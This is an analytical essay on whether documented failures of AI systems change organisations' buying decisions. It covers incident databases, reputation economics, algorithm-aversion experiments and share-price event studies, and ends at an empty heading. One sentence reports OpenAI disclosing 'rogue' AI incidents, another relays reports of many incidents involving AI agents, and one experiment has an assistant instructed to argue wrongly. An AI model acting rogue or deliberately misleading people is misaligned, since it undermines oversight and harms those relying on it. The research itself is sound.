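# Do field failures of AI systems change buyers' adoption decisions?

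## What counts as a field failure, and what would a change in buying look like?

A field failure is a documented case of an artificial intelligence (AI) system performing badly or causing harm, either in real use or in a buyer's trial before committing to it. For example, hospital software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may miss patients who have it, or a driverless taxi may hit a pedestrian. Organisations keep buying AI systems as such cases accumulate, and it is not obvious whether the failures affect their buying decisions.

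If field failures change what buyers adopt, a seller whose product fails loses customers, and every seller has a commercial reason to build reliable systems even where no law requires it. If buyers carry on regardless, reliability depends much more on regulation, lawsuits and developers' own standards. There is some evidence that exposing poor performance changes how firms behave. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), a study of what companies tell investors about AI, cites two precedents. US mines had fewer injuries once their operators had to report safety records to investors, and providers of several AI systems reduced the differences in error rates within those systems after an outside audit published them. But managers can react to embarrassment or fear of a regulator without losing any customers, and markets reward reliability only if buyers change what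 they buy.

### Four kinds of failure

*How Does AI Fail Us?* (Zhan, Sun and Miranda, 2023) sorts 466 reported incidents into six modes by what went wrong, including malfunction, misuse and algorithmic bias. For a question about buying, sorting failures by how buyers learn about them is more useful.

An accident is a single harmful event. In December 2025 a Hellobike robotaxi struck two pedestrians in Zhuzhou, China, and the city suspended the service. Accidents are hard to overlook, but one accident is weak evidence of how often a system fails, and the seller can often blame someone else for it.

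Poor accuracy may stay hidden until outside researchers compare a product's predictions with what later happened and find that it does worse than its maker claimed. The people using it may not have noticed, since a doctor, for example, sees one patient at a time and gets no alert when the product misses a case.

Documented bias means a system's errors fall more heavily on one group than on another. A system can be accurate on average and still be biased, so a buyer may get roughly what it paid for while other people suffer from the mistakes.

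A failure in a buyer's trial happens before the main purchase, and the public may never hear about it. The buyer sees the failure firsthand and can still decide not to buy with little loss, so if failures ever change buying decisions, they should do so at this stage.

Deliberate misuse does not count as a field failure. When a swindler clones a voice to extort money, the software works, and its buyers have no reason to cancel.

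### Buyer, user and affected person

The buyer is whoever decides to pay for a system. The people who use it and the people it affects may be different people. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), a periodic digest of new entries in the AI Incident Database, describes a February 2026 case in which a sepsis alert, reportedly AI-generated, nearly led to a dialysis patient receiving intravenous fluids that may have been inappropriate, but a clinician intervened. In a typical hospital, administrators pay for such software, clinicians respond to its alerts and patients live with the results. A clinician who catches an error protects the patient, but this may also mean that the people who decide on renewal never hear about the failure.

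Some affected people have no dealings with the buyer, so they cannot respond by cancelling a subscription. Atherton also lists a Tennessee woman who spent months in jail over a fraud case in North Dakota after an apparent facial-recognition error. Earlier research reviewed by Allmendinger and colleagues found that AI incidents often harm third parties, groups or society at large, rather than the system's users. Their own study groups organisations that provide AI and organisations that deploy it together as "AI actors". That suits a study of accountability, but a study of buying has to distinguish sellers from buyers.

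### How far a response can go

An adoption decision is a choice to buy, renew, expand, pause, replace or abandon a system. After a failure a buyer has roughly five courses open to it, in rising order of strength:

1. **No change.** The buyer renews or expands as planned.
2. **Tighter terms.** The buyer keeps the system but wants something in return, such as a repair, a lower price, a warranty or a human check on the output.
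3. **Pause.** The buyer stops using the system for a time and leaves open whether it will return.
4. **Replacement.** The buyer moves to another product that does the same job.
5. **Abandonment.** The buyer gives the system up and puts no other AI in its place.

Most responses seem to fall at the weak end of this scale. Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RealHarm*, reviewed more than 700 publicly reported incidents and kept 68 in which a chatbot or similar system had misbehaved and the conversation was on record. Of these, 69% led to no operational change, 19% to a patch and 12% to a complete shutdown. The sample is small, and not every shutdown in it was a buyer's decision. Microsoft, for example, withdrew Tay, a chatbot it had made itself. The shutdowns by the parcel company DPD and a Chevrolet dealership are more relevant here, though a shutdown alone doesn't show whether the company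 later bought a different chatbot.

Other consequences can be serious without being adoption decisions. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a taxonomy of responses to AI incidents, covers immediate restrictions, technical and governance changes, and legal and financial penalties. In a California case it includes, lawyers filed a brief with false AI-generated citations. The judge struck the supplemental briefs, and two law firms had to pay the defence $31,000. Either firm could have paid its share and kept using the same software.

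A buyer can also respond at the level of the product, the supplier or the technology. Suppose a hospital is unhappy with its sepsis alert. In a product response, it drops that alert, perhaps for a newer one from the same company. In a supplier response, it stops buying anything from that company. In a technology response, it stops using predictive alerts and goes back to manual checks by nurses.

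The effect on the seller depends heavily on the level at which buyers react. A supplier loses little when a customer replaces an old version with a new one. When the customer leaves for a competitor, the supplier loses the revenue and a more reliable rival may gain it. The market argument relies on this reaction. When buyers turn against the whole technology, careful sellers lose sales along with the careless one, so a good record protects a firm less.

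### What buyers would have done anyway

The effect of a failure is the difference between what buyers did and what they would have done without it, which nobody can observe. When a technology is spreading quickly, a failure can reduce adoption even while the number of users rises. Suppose 100 hospitals use an alert when a damaging study appears, and 130 use it a year later. If 160 would have used it without the study, the study reduced the number of users by 30.

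A fall in use can also mislead. In Zhuzhou the city stopped the robotaxi service, so we can't tell from the suspension whether passengers would have kept riding. A hospital may drop a tool it can no longer afford and cite the tool's errors. A new government may cancel a welfare risk score that its ministers had opposed for years. In both cases the failure is real and the buyer may cite it sincerely, but the buyer might have made the same decision without it.

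A before-and-after comparison also has to start from the day buyers learned of the failure, because they cannot react to one they have not heard of. That day may be long after the event and may differ from one buyer to the next. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed four more "rogue" AI incidents. It rated two as critical but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they occurred (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

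### What reaches the record

The AI Incident Database, an open archive of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The yearly count was under 100 until 2022. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a separate monitor that automatically collects news reports in several languages. Its monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026, when the six-month average was 326. The OECD monitor therefore records about as many incidents in a month as the AI Incident Database does in a year.

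Neither number is a failure rate, because neither has a denominator such as the number of systems in use, the decisions they made or the miles they drove. The OECD notes on its website that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even as they seem to attract more coverage. That share has a denominator, but it is the amount of AI news, not the amount of AI use.

The counts also depend on who looks for incidents and where they look. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that incident databases rely mainly on media reports and have no equivalent of the investigators who examine air crashes. Stanford HAI warns that the AI Incident Database leans towards English-language media and high-visibility cases, and that its editors keep revising the totals for past years. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* for May to July (2026) lists 148 new entries, including a conspicuous cluster from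 Kosovo. The cluster is partly the result of Atherton searching the Kosovan press for older cases, and he cautions against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs. One of the new entries, a wrongful arrest in Maryland, dates from June 2021. Scams, influence operations and synthetic sexual imagery make up 64 of the 148, and in most of those the software did what the person running it wanted. Eighteen entries involve robots, vehicles and other systems in the physical world.

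The number of reported incidents can rise while harm falls. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compares database reports about self-driving cars with collision records from California's Department of Motor Vehicles. After the robotaxi company Cruise was suspended in October 2023, incident reports rose by 0.37 standard deviations because media coverage surged, while Cruise's recorded collisions fell to almost zero.

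Surveys avoid some of this because they cover a known number of organisations. In a survey by the AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey, reported by Stanford HAI, 8% of organisations said they had experienced an AI incident in 2024. The share was the same in 2025, while the AI Incident Database's count rose by 55%. Among organisations that reported incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%, so failures may have become more frequent where they were already happening. But organisations can only report incidents they notice and are willing to admit.

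Many failures stay out of public view. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relays an Axios report of at least tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents at OpenAI and other developers, most with no known real-world harm. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to the securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2%.

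In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) explain that a failure leaves a usable record only if the press notices it, the record names an organisation, and researchers can trace that organisation to a listed company. They began with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026, excluded 398 that named only generic or individual actors, and had 307 left after further exclusions. Companies specifically mentioned only four of those 307 in their US securities filings over the following twelve months.

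These filters probably distort the evidence about buying in both directions. A cancelled contract makes the news, which helps put the failure on record, so the known cases may exaggerate how often buyers react. But a hospital that lets a subscription lapse doesn't announce it, so non-renewal could be the most common response and leave almost no trace. It is hard to say which distortion is larger.

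### Evidence that could settle it

The obvious remedy is a comparison group. Researchers would take buyers exposed to a failure, find similar buyers who were not, and follow both from before the news until well after it. Suppose that renewals among owners of the failed alert fall from 90% to 80%, while renewals among similar hospitals with a rival product fall from 90% to 87%. The estimated effect is the change in the first group minus the change in the second:

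(80 − 90) − (87 − 90) = −7 percentage points.

The subtraction removes the effect of whatever hit both groups, such as a tight budget year. It works only if the groups would otherwise have followed the same trend and no regulator intervened in only one of them. It also works badly when news of the failure reaches the comparison group. If every hospital reads the same damaging study and grows wary of sepsis alerts in general, the seven points measure only the extra reaction against the one product, and a retreat from the technology as a whole could go unnoticed.

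Another way to measure a failure's effect is to compare buyers whose contracts came up for renewal just before the news with buyers whose contracts came up just after. The two groups should be similar, because they signed multi-year contracts long before anyone knew a failure was coming. If their renewal rates differ, that would be good evidence that the failure affected their decisions.

Simple before-and-after tests are much weaker. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compares reported risk in the six months before and after each of 17 events in the history of self-driving cars, including fatal crashes, regulatory actions and company decisions. None of the 17 shows a statistically significant change after a correction for running many tests. The test could detect only a large shift in so short a window, and it measures incident reports, not purchases.

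Share prices allow better comparisons because the rest of the market provides a benchmark, but they reflect the decisions of investors, not buyers. Purchasing records are mostly private, so the available evidence is usually the date of the failure, the date of the buyer's decision and the buyer's own account of its reasons. Such a case is stronger evidence if the buyer acted before any regulator did, had the money to continue, and cut back while similar buyers without the failed product kept spending.

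## When should a failure be expected to cost a seller its customers?

Economists have long argued that sellers keep quality up, even when no court or regulator makes them, because they want their customers to come back. Klein and Leffler (1981) worked out when that motive is strong enough in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. In their model, buyers cannot tell good quality from poor before they pay, nobody enforces promises, and managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. The model also assumes that if a firm delivers less than it promised to one buyer, all the others hear of it and never trust the firm again.

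Even a punishment this severe may not deter cheating. Under perfect competition the price just covers the cost of a good product, so an honest firm earns no profit on future sales and loses nothing if they disappear. It would earn more by making a low-quality version, selling it once at the high-quality price and leaving the market. Buyers expect this, so they won't pay for high quality. Klein and Leffler conclude that the threat of losing customers deters cheating only if the price is far enough above the costs a firm could recover by shutting down. The present value of the profit on future sales must exceed the one-time gain from cheating.

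Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, reaches a similar result and treats the margin as the return on a seller's investment in its good name. Shapiro's 1980 working paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, gives a formula for the price that keeps a seller honest:

price = c + r × (c − c₀)

Here c is the cost of making one unit of the good product, c₀ is the cost of the worst product on the market, and r is the interest rate over the time between one sale and the next. With c at $100, c₀ at $60 and r at 5%, the good product has to sell for $102. The margin must be much larger if buyers are slow to discover the product's quality. Under Shapiro's formulas, the price rises to about $125 if quality takes ten periods to show, and to $120 if buyers have only a one-in-ten chance of observing it each period. He names safety features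 as something buyers find hard to detect even after purchase. Concern for reputation is therefore likely to motivate AI sellers more to improve speed and ease of use, which buyers notice within a week, than to reduce rare, serious errors.

### When skimping pays

A simpler version of the trade-off leaves prices aside and asks whether a given shortcut pays. A seller gains by skimping on testing, maintenance or repairs when

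S > q × d × W

A shortcut is profitable when S > q × d × W, where S is the money it saves, q is the added probability of a failure that buyers notice and attribute to the product, d is the share of customers who leave because of that failure, and W is the present value of all the profit the seller expects from its customer base. If S is $10 million, q is 0.2 and W is $500 million, the expected loss is $100 million × d, so the shortcut is profitable only if fewer than 10% of customers would leave.

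In Klein and Leffler's model, q and d both equal 1, so no seller would give up $500 million to save $10 million. Both values are probably much smaller for AI sellers. Suppose skimping adds a 50% chance of a serious failure, buyers notice 80% of such failures, and they blame the product for half of those. Multiplying the three gives the q of 0.2. If buyers blame the product only one time in ten, q drops to 0.04, and half the customers would have to leave before skimping became unprofitable.

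Customers who stay but demand a discount also reduce W, so losing 10% of profit to tougher terms deters a seller as much as losing 10% of its customers. Fines and damages would add to the loss. Customers who were going to leave anyway don't count towards d, even if they cite the failure as their reason.

### How much one failure tells a buyer

Buyers in Klein and Leffler's model know for certain when a firm has cheated, but buyers of AI rarely do, because careful sellers' systems also fail. These buyers have to infer from a failure what kind of system they own, and the size of d depends partly on how much the failure changes their view of it.

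Suppose a system fails once per 1,000 uses if it is reliable and once per 100 uses if it is not, and a buyer starts out 80% sure that it is reliable. The buyer tries it once and it fails. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the chance that the system is reliable is now

(0.8 × 0.001) / (0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.01) ≈ 29%.

Now suppose the buyer has had no trouble itself but reads that the system failed at least once in 1,000 uses elsewhere. An unreliable system would almost certainly fail at least once in that many uses, but even a reliable one would have a 63% chance of doing so. The news therefore lowers the buyer's confidence only to about 72%.

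Suppose each use is worth $5 to the buyer after paying for the system, and each failure costs the buyer $1,000. The buyer keeps the system as long as it expects failures to cost less than $5 per use on average.

| What the buyer has learned | Chance the system is reliable | Expected failure rate | Expected loss per use | Expected loss if the buyer bears half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80% | 0.28% | $2.80 | $1.40 |
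| One failure in a single use of its own | 29% | 0.74% | $7.43 | $3.71 |
| News of at least one failure in 1,000 uses elsewhere | 72% | 0.36% | $3.55 | $1.78 |
| An audit that counts five failures in 1,000 uses | 25% | 0.78% | $7.79 | $3.89 |

The buyer drops the system after its own failure but keeps it after the news. If patients, passengers or an insurer bear half of each loss, the buyer keeps the system in every row of the table, even those where it is fairly sure the product is bad.

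News of a failure becomes less informative as a product spreads. After 10,000 uses, reliable and unreliable systems alike are almost certain to have failed at least once, so a report of a failure somewhere leaves the buyer's confidence in the system at 80%. Incident databases have the same limitation because they don't count uses. An audit that counts both failures and uses can change the buyer's confidence even more than a failure the buyer experiences. If buyers reason this way, a seller should lose more customers after a careful outside evaluation than after a dramatic headline, provided that buyers read the evaluation.

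A good record also gives a seller some protection. A buyer who starts 95% sure that the system is reliable is still 66% sure after it fails the one time the buyer uses it. The buyer's expected loss is then $4.10 per use, so it stays. The example leaves out the tendency of real AI systems to repeat their errors. A model that misreads one unusual patient will probably misread the next patient like that, so a buyer who sees many such patients has reason to react more strongly than the table suggests.

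### Five conditions for losing customers

Putting the skimping condition and the updating example together, a seller should expect a failure to cost it customers when five conditions hold:

1. The failure is visible to the people who decide whether to renew.
2. Those people attribute it to the product, and not to their own staff, a difficult case or bad luck.
3. The failure is costly to the buyer, and not only to others.
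4. The buyer has an acceptable alternative, either a rival product or the old way of doing the job.
5. Switching is cheap compared with what the buyer expects to gain from it.

Visibility and attribution determine q, while cost to the buyer, alternatives and switching costs determine d. The terms multiply, so the penalty is close to zero when any one condition fails badly, even if the other four hold.

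When a professional uses AI to serve a client, the client may blame the professional for errors rather than the software. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) examined advisory services in which an AI assistant helped catch and correct errors. Trust and willingness to use the service again both fell when there were errors, but the human adviser bore most of the penalty. The assistant received little or no credit for its corrections. If that holds more widely, a professional's presence may shield a supplier from blame but also keep it from earning a reputation for preventing mistakes. Both effects would give the supplier less reason to invest in reliability.

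In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) distinguishes product accidents, which hurt the customer, from accidents that hurt outsiders. He argues that market forces add to a seller's incentive to prevent the first kind but do too little to discipline sellers over the second, especially when the harm is catastrophic. Trout favours insurance as a remedy and works for a company that insures AI risks, but the distinction doesn't depend on that. A logistics firm pays for the parcels its delivery robot drops, while a welfare office whose risk score flags the wrong families may lose nothing until someone sues or a newspaper reports it.

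Switching costs can outweigh a justified loss of confidence. The buyer who has read about a failure elsewhere now expects to lose $3.55 per use. The same buyer is still 80% sure of a rival system that has had no bad press, and expects to lose $2.80 per use with it. Switching would therefore save $0.75 per use, or $75,000 a year for a buyer with 100,000 uses a year. If new software, integration and retraining cost $300,000, switching would take four years to pay for itself, or eight years if the buyer bears only half of each loss. Many buyers in that position would renew the product even though they think less of it.

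### Products that buyers cannot judge

The visibility condition fails almost by definition for credence goods, whose quality buyers often can't judge even after using them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives the stock examples of two other types: clothes are search goods, which shoppers can inspect before buying, and wine is an experience good, which they can judge once they drink it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods to these types. The standard example is a car repair, where the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part or only an adjustment.

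*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) defines credence goods narrowly, as those where the expert seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs. The seller can then provide too little or too much, or charge for work it never did. The paper cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a physician or a member of a physician's family to have one of seven major operations, so well-informed customers apparently bought less surgery. The looser sense of the term, which matters most for AI, covers any product whose quality the buyer cannot judge well even after using it.

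Hospitals can have trouble telling whether a sepsis alert has failed. If the alert fires, doctors give antibiotics and the patient recovers, the warning may have saved the patient, or the patient may never have had sepsis. If it doesn't fire and a patient deteriorates, staff may see only the ordinary course of a severe illness. A drone crash is much easier to recognize as a failure. So buyers will probably abandon bad drones sooner than bad prediction software, even if the software does more harm.

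Markets for credence goods don't always fail. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, sellers have reason to be honest when customers are alike, getting the diagnosis from one expert and the treatment from another would be wasteful, and customers can verify what they received or are legally protected against inadequate treatment. Their example of verification is a motorist who asks the mechanic to put the replaced part in the boot. A hospital can do something similar by running a product on its own past records before signing a contract.

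*Reputation and Product Quality* (Rogerson, 1983) finds that better firms end up with more customers even when buyers judge quality only imperfectly after use, because fewer customers leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in more. *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro, 1982) shows that reputation works imperfectly because it rewards good quality only after a lag. When sellers set their quality once and for all, they set it lower than they would if buyers were fully informed.

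### When rivals share the damage

Klein and Leffler assume that buyers know which firm made each product, so a failure harms only the seller whose product failed. They note that if buyers cannot tell the makers apart, one firm's poor product reduces the whole industry's future sales, and each firm has too little reason to maintain quality.

Tirole (1996), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, models cases where outsiders have some information about each member of a group but not enough, so they also rely on what they know of the group. In his 1993 draft, which applies the idea to corruption, a single bad episode can leave a group distrusted long after the people responsible have gone, because newcomers who meet suspicion whatever they do have little reason to behave well. Tirole wrote about officials and about workers inside a firm, but extending the theory to AI suppliers seems natural,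 since few buyers could say how one company's model differs from another's in the ways that cause failures.

Trout argues that an AI disaster would damage the whole industry's reputation, and compares it to the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. Part of the loss in the skimping condition would then fall on firms that did nothing wrong. If ten sellers shared a loss of trust equally, the one that took the shortcut would bear a tenth of it.

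Shared reputation also weakens the case for switching. If the news makes the buyer in the earlier example doubt the rival system as much as its own, the $0.75 advantage disappears. The buyer then either keeps what it has or gives up on the technology. A failure can also send customers to competitors. Theory allows both outcomes, and which one dominates probably depends on how well buyers can trace a failure to something one seller did.

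### How people react when an algorithm errs

The calculations above assume a buyer who weighs evidence dispassionately. Experiments suggest that people often don't, and that they can judge software more harshly than they judge each other.

The best-known evidence comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five experiments with 2,367 participants in all. In three, people in a university laboratory played admissions officers and used application files to predict how well business students had gone on to do. In the other two, people recruited online guessed how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data. Four experiments randomly assigned participants to see the model's forecasts next to the true results, to make their own forecasts and see how they had done, to do both,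 or to do neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's, which were usually their own but in one experiment were a stranger's.

The model was more accurate than the humans throughout. Human forecasts had 15% to 29% more error in the student task and 90% to 97% more in the airline task. Of the participants who saw both perform, 83% saw the model do better. Yet in all four experiments with a comparison group, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Among those who had seen it do better than the human, the drop was statistically significant in three of the four experiments. Seeing the human err did not make people significantly less likely to choose the human.

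In the first experiment, people who had seen the model perform were also less confident in it. Their confidence averaged 2.49 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.04 among people with no experience of the model. People's confidence in their own forecasts averaged 2.70 without experience and 2.47 after seeing their own results, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Some loss of confidence was reasonable. In the largest experiment, participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to place about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it managed only 6. They also expected to get about 17 right themselves and would have managed 2, so disappointment with the model didn't justify switching to their own, worse forecasts. Among people in that experiment who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, 63% chose it if they had not seen it err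 and 55% if they had. That eight-point drop would matter to a seller, though most of these people still chose the model.

The cause is still unsettled. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes later work by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti, who suggest that people will take a risk on a human for a better chance of an exceptionally accurate answer, not because they dislike algorithms as such. This explanation is somewhat at odds with the 2015 data, in which every group rated the model more likely than the human to be exactly right.

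Algorithm aversion is fairly easy to reduce. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers told 288 participants that a model for predicting students' test results was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants could not change the forecasts, 32% chose to use the model. The share was 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. Those who could make small adjustments changed the forecasts by less than 5 percentiles on average, so being allowed to make changes seems to have mattered more than the changes themselves. In a later experiment in the paper, people who could adjust the output did not lose confidence in the model after it erred, and were more willing to go on using it. Many AI products leave the final decision to a doctor, an officer or an editor, which may protect their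 sellers from algorithm aversion whether or not it catches errors.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported a seemingly opposite result in *Algorithm appreciation*. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds", and guessed again. Half believed the advice came from an algorithm, and half believed it came from other people. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they believed it came from other people. The researchers found similar results for forecasts of pop songs' chart positions and of romantic attraction.

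The two sets of findings mostly fit together. Logg and colleagues note that in the 2015 experiments too, people who had not seen the model perform usually preferred it. Buyers may well start out favouring software and turn against it when they see it fail, which would make failures matter more. Logg and colleagues also cite older work that fits less well, in which people still preferred an expert system's advice after seeing it make mistakes. In Logg and colleagues' experiments, participants favoured the algorithm less when the alternative was their own judgement. Professional forecasters relied on it less than lay people did, and their estimates were less accurate as a result.

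The older experiments took for granted that people would learn when advice was wrong, but experiments with current AI models suggest that failures may not reduce trust without that feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI assistant instructed to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to accept a helpful assistant's advice 67% of the time and an unhelpful one's 21% of the time. Without that feedback, an assistant that was always wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right.

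Trust in the assistants started high and fell only after people were shown that the advice was bad. In a further experiment, which gave feedback, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. A good record also raised trust in the AI more than it raised trust in people. This difference can also be read as a mixed record lowering trust in the AI more, which is consistent with algorithm aversion. The experiments used short conversations about puzzles, and the first used undergraduates. Still, the theory of credence goods would predict this dependence on feedback, and people in many workplaces have no correct answers to check advice against.

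### Individuals and organisations

In these experiments, the same person sees the error, bears the loss and can switch with one click. In an organisation, as in the hospital with the sepsis alert, different people see the error, bear the loss and decide whether to switch, and a contract may make switching expensive. Organisations will therefore probably respond less to a failure than individuals do.

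Large buyers also have better evidence. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants judged the model on 10 or 15 forecasts, while a large buyer can examine thousands of cases and compare the product with its own staff. A buyer that does this should be less likely to drop a good product after one vivid mistake, and more likely to drop a bad one even if its failures have never made the news. Expertise alone may not help, since Logg and colleagues' professionals relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

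*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) models how a rational organisation would assign work. The organisation gives each task to whichever worker, human or AI, costs least after an allowance for risk, which for AI covers unreliability, breaches of rules and damage to reputation. The choice changes only when the ranking of costs flips, and the change can then be abrupt. A failure would raise the AI's risk allowance, so a minor one should change nothing, while a large enough one could end the deployment. The model therefore gives a reason not to expect every failure to reduce buying slightly, but it has no data behind it and describes how organisations should choose, not how they do.

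Nearly all of the experiments also ask people to choose between an algorithm and a human, not between two suppliers' algorithms. They can show whether people stop using a technology after it fails, but not whether people switch from a careless supplier to a careful one, which matters most for the market argument. If organisations reacted as Dietvorst and colleagues' participants did, they would go back to relying on their own staff after a failure, and the more reliable competitor would gain nothing.

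## Do investors mark down firms after AI failures?

Share prices are public, unlike most purchasing records, and they move within minutes of bad news. An investor who expects an AI failure to drive customers away has a reason to sell the company's shares before the lost sales appear in its accounts. If investors predict buyers' decisions well, a fall in the share price is an early, indirect sign of those decisions. But shares can also fall for many other reasons.

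### How an event study works

An event study estimates how much a particular piece of news moved a share price. The method relies on the efficient markets hypothesis, which the textbook chapter *Event Studies* describes as the idea that prices already reflect all available information. If so, only news that investors did not expect should move prices.

Researchers pick a window, often three days, around the day the news came out. They use an earlier, quieter period to estimate how the firm's share price usually moves with the market. Suppose a software company is worth $10 billion and its share price usually moves 1.2% for each 1% move in the market. On Tuesday, a newspaper reports that the company's AI product has been giving customers wrong answers.

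| Day | Market return | Expected return on the share | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | +0.5% | +0.6% | +0.4% | −0.2% |
| Tuesday | −1.0% | −1.2% | −4.2% | −3.0% |
| Wednesday | −0.5% | −0.6% | −0.2% | +0.4% |

The share's daily returns add up to −4.0%, of which the market's decline accounts for 1.2 points. The remaining −2.8% is the cumulative abnormal return, a loss of $280 million for shareholders.

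A single case like this is weak evidence. If the share's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 1.5 points on an ordinary day, its standard deviation over three days is about 2.6 points (1.5 × √3), so a 2.8-point fall could easily happen without any news. Averaging across 100 unrelated failures reduces the standard error to about 0.26 points, so an average loss of 1% would be clearly distinguishable from chance.

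The benchmark can also distort estimates of a firm's loss. *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), from the economics consultancy Brattle, uses the example of bad news at the chipmaker Intel that raises the share price of its competitor AMD. An industry index that includes AMD then rises, so comparing Intel with that index exaggerates Intel's loss. If a failure instead lowers competitors' share prices, the index falls too, and the comparison understates the loss.

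### What the $280 million could be

Suppose investors expect the software company to spend $60 million on repairs, $40 million on a fine and $80 million on lawsuits. That leaves $100 million as the reputational penalty. But investors rarely publish such estimates, so researchers must estimate the direct costs themselves, and any cost they miss gets counted as part of the penalty. Besides lost customers, *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) lists several costs to hacked companies that researchers could miss, including interrupted business, stolen intellectual property and higher borrowing costs.

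A company's share price can fall even when investors expect no loss of profit. A company that will earn $500 million a year indefinitely is worth $10 billion to investors who require a 5% return. If they come to see it as riskier and require 5.15%, its value falls by nearly 3%, to about $9.7 billion, even though it has lost no customers.

Investors seem to have marked down some companies over AI risk when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) compares US companies outside the technology sector by their ESG scores, which rate how well a company handles environmental, social and governance matters. In the two weeks after the release, the fifth of companies with the worst scores had abnormal returns of −2.9%, and the fifth with the best scores had +1.0%. The price of options that insure against a crash rose more for companies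 with weak social scores, but analysts did not revise their earnings forecasts differently for the two groups. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors wanted a higher return for bearing the risk of an AI disaster. ChatGPT's release was not a field failure, but investors could respond to one in the same way.

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) looks for a lasting version of this premium using 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risk. Only misinformation, among the several kinds of risk it covers, is consistently priced in share returns. The paper connects that price to uncertainty about AI policy, which has little to do with whether a company's customers are satisfied.

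### Share prices after AI failures

The broadest direct evidence is *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024), an event study of 120 AI service failures at listed companies. Share prices fell on average after a failure. Small companies lost proportionally more than large ones, and recent failures led to larger losses than older ones. Accuracy failures led to the largest losses, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness.

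That ranking fits the idea that buyers react mainly to failures that hurt them, since unfairness often hurts other people. But the order is uncertain, because each type has only 30 cases if the 120 split evenly. With as much noise as in the earlier example, two types would have to differ by about 1.3 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

Arithmetic can explain the size effect. Losing $50 million of business takes 5% off the value of a $1 billion company but only 0.05% off that of a $100 billion company. Even if both companies' customers reacted identically, an event study would detect only the smaller company's loss.

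Song and colleagues also treat these failures as a cost of adopting AI, so the company whose shares fall may be the one that bought the AI system. A retailer whose purchased chatbot misleads shoppers might lose some of them, while the chatbot's maker loses nothing unless the retailer cancels. Investors who sell the retailer's shares are predicting how shoppers will react, and may have no view on whether the retailer will switch suppliers.

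Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, report a far larger average short-term abnormal loss, 21.04%, for AI incidents at five US banks and financial firms. The three-day loss for the financial industry as a whole was 0.13%.

Five firms are too few to support an average as precise as −21.04%. A single collapse could produce that figure if, for example, four firms lost 5% each and the fifth lost 85.2%. Even if the losses were fairly similar, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −33% to −9%. With a standard deviation above 17 points, it would include zero.

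It is also unclear which way the causation runs. Durongkadej and colleagues find that firms with AI incidents have higher bankruptcy risk and lower operating cash flow than firms without them. Incidents could lower cash flow by driving customers away, but a bank already in trouble may also have more incidents, and its shares may be falling anyway. The study is some evidence that investors can react badly to an AI incident at a financial firm, but very weak evidence that a typical incident lowers a firm's value by a fifth.

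The loss for the wider industry is small even compared with the reaction to ordinary AI news. Keil, Martin and Schiereck studied 526 AI-related announcements by large European companies in *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?* and found an average abnormal return of −0.176% over three days. The comparison is loose because the samples differ, but a drop of 0.1% to 0.2% after AI news doesn't necessarily mean that anything failed.

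### How significant losses can disappear

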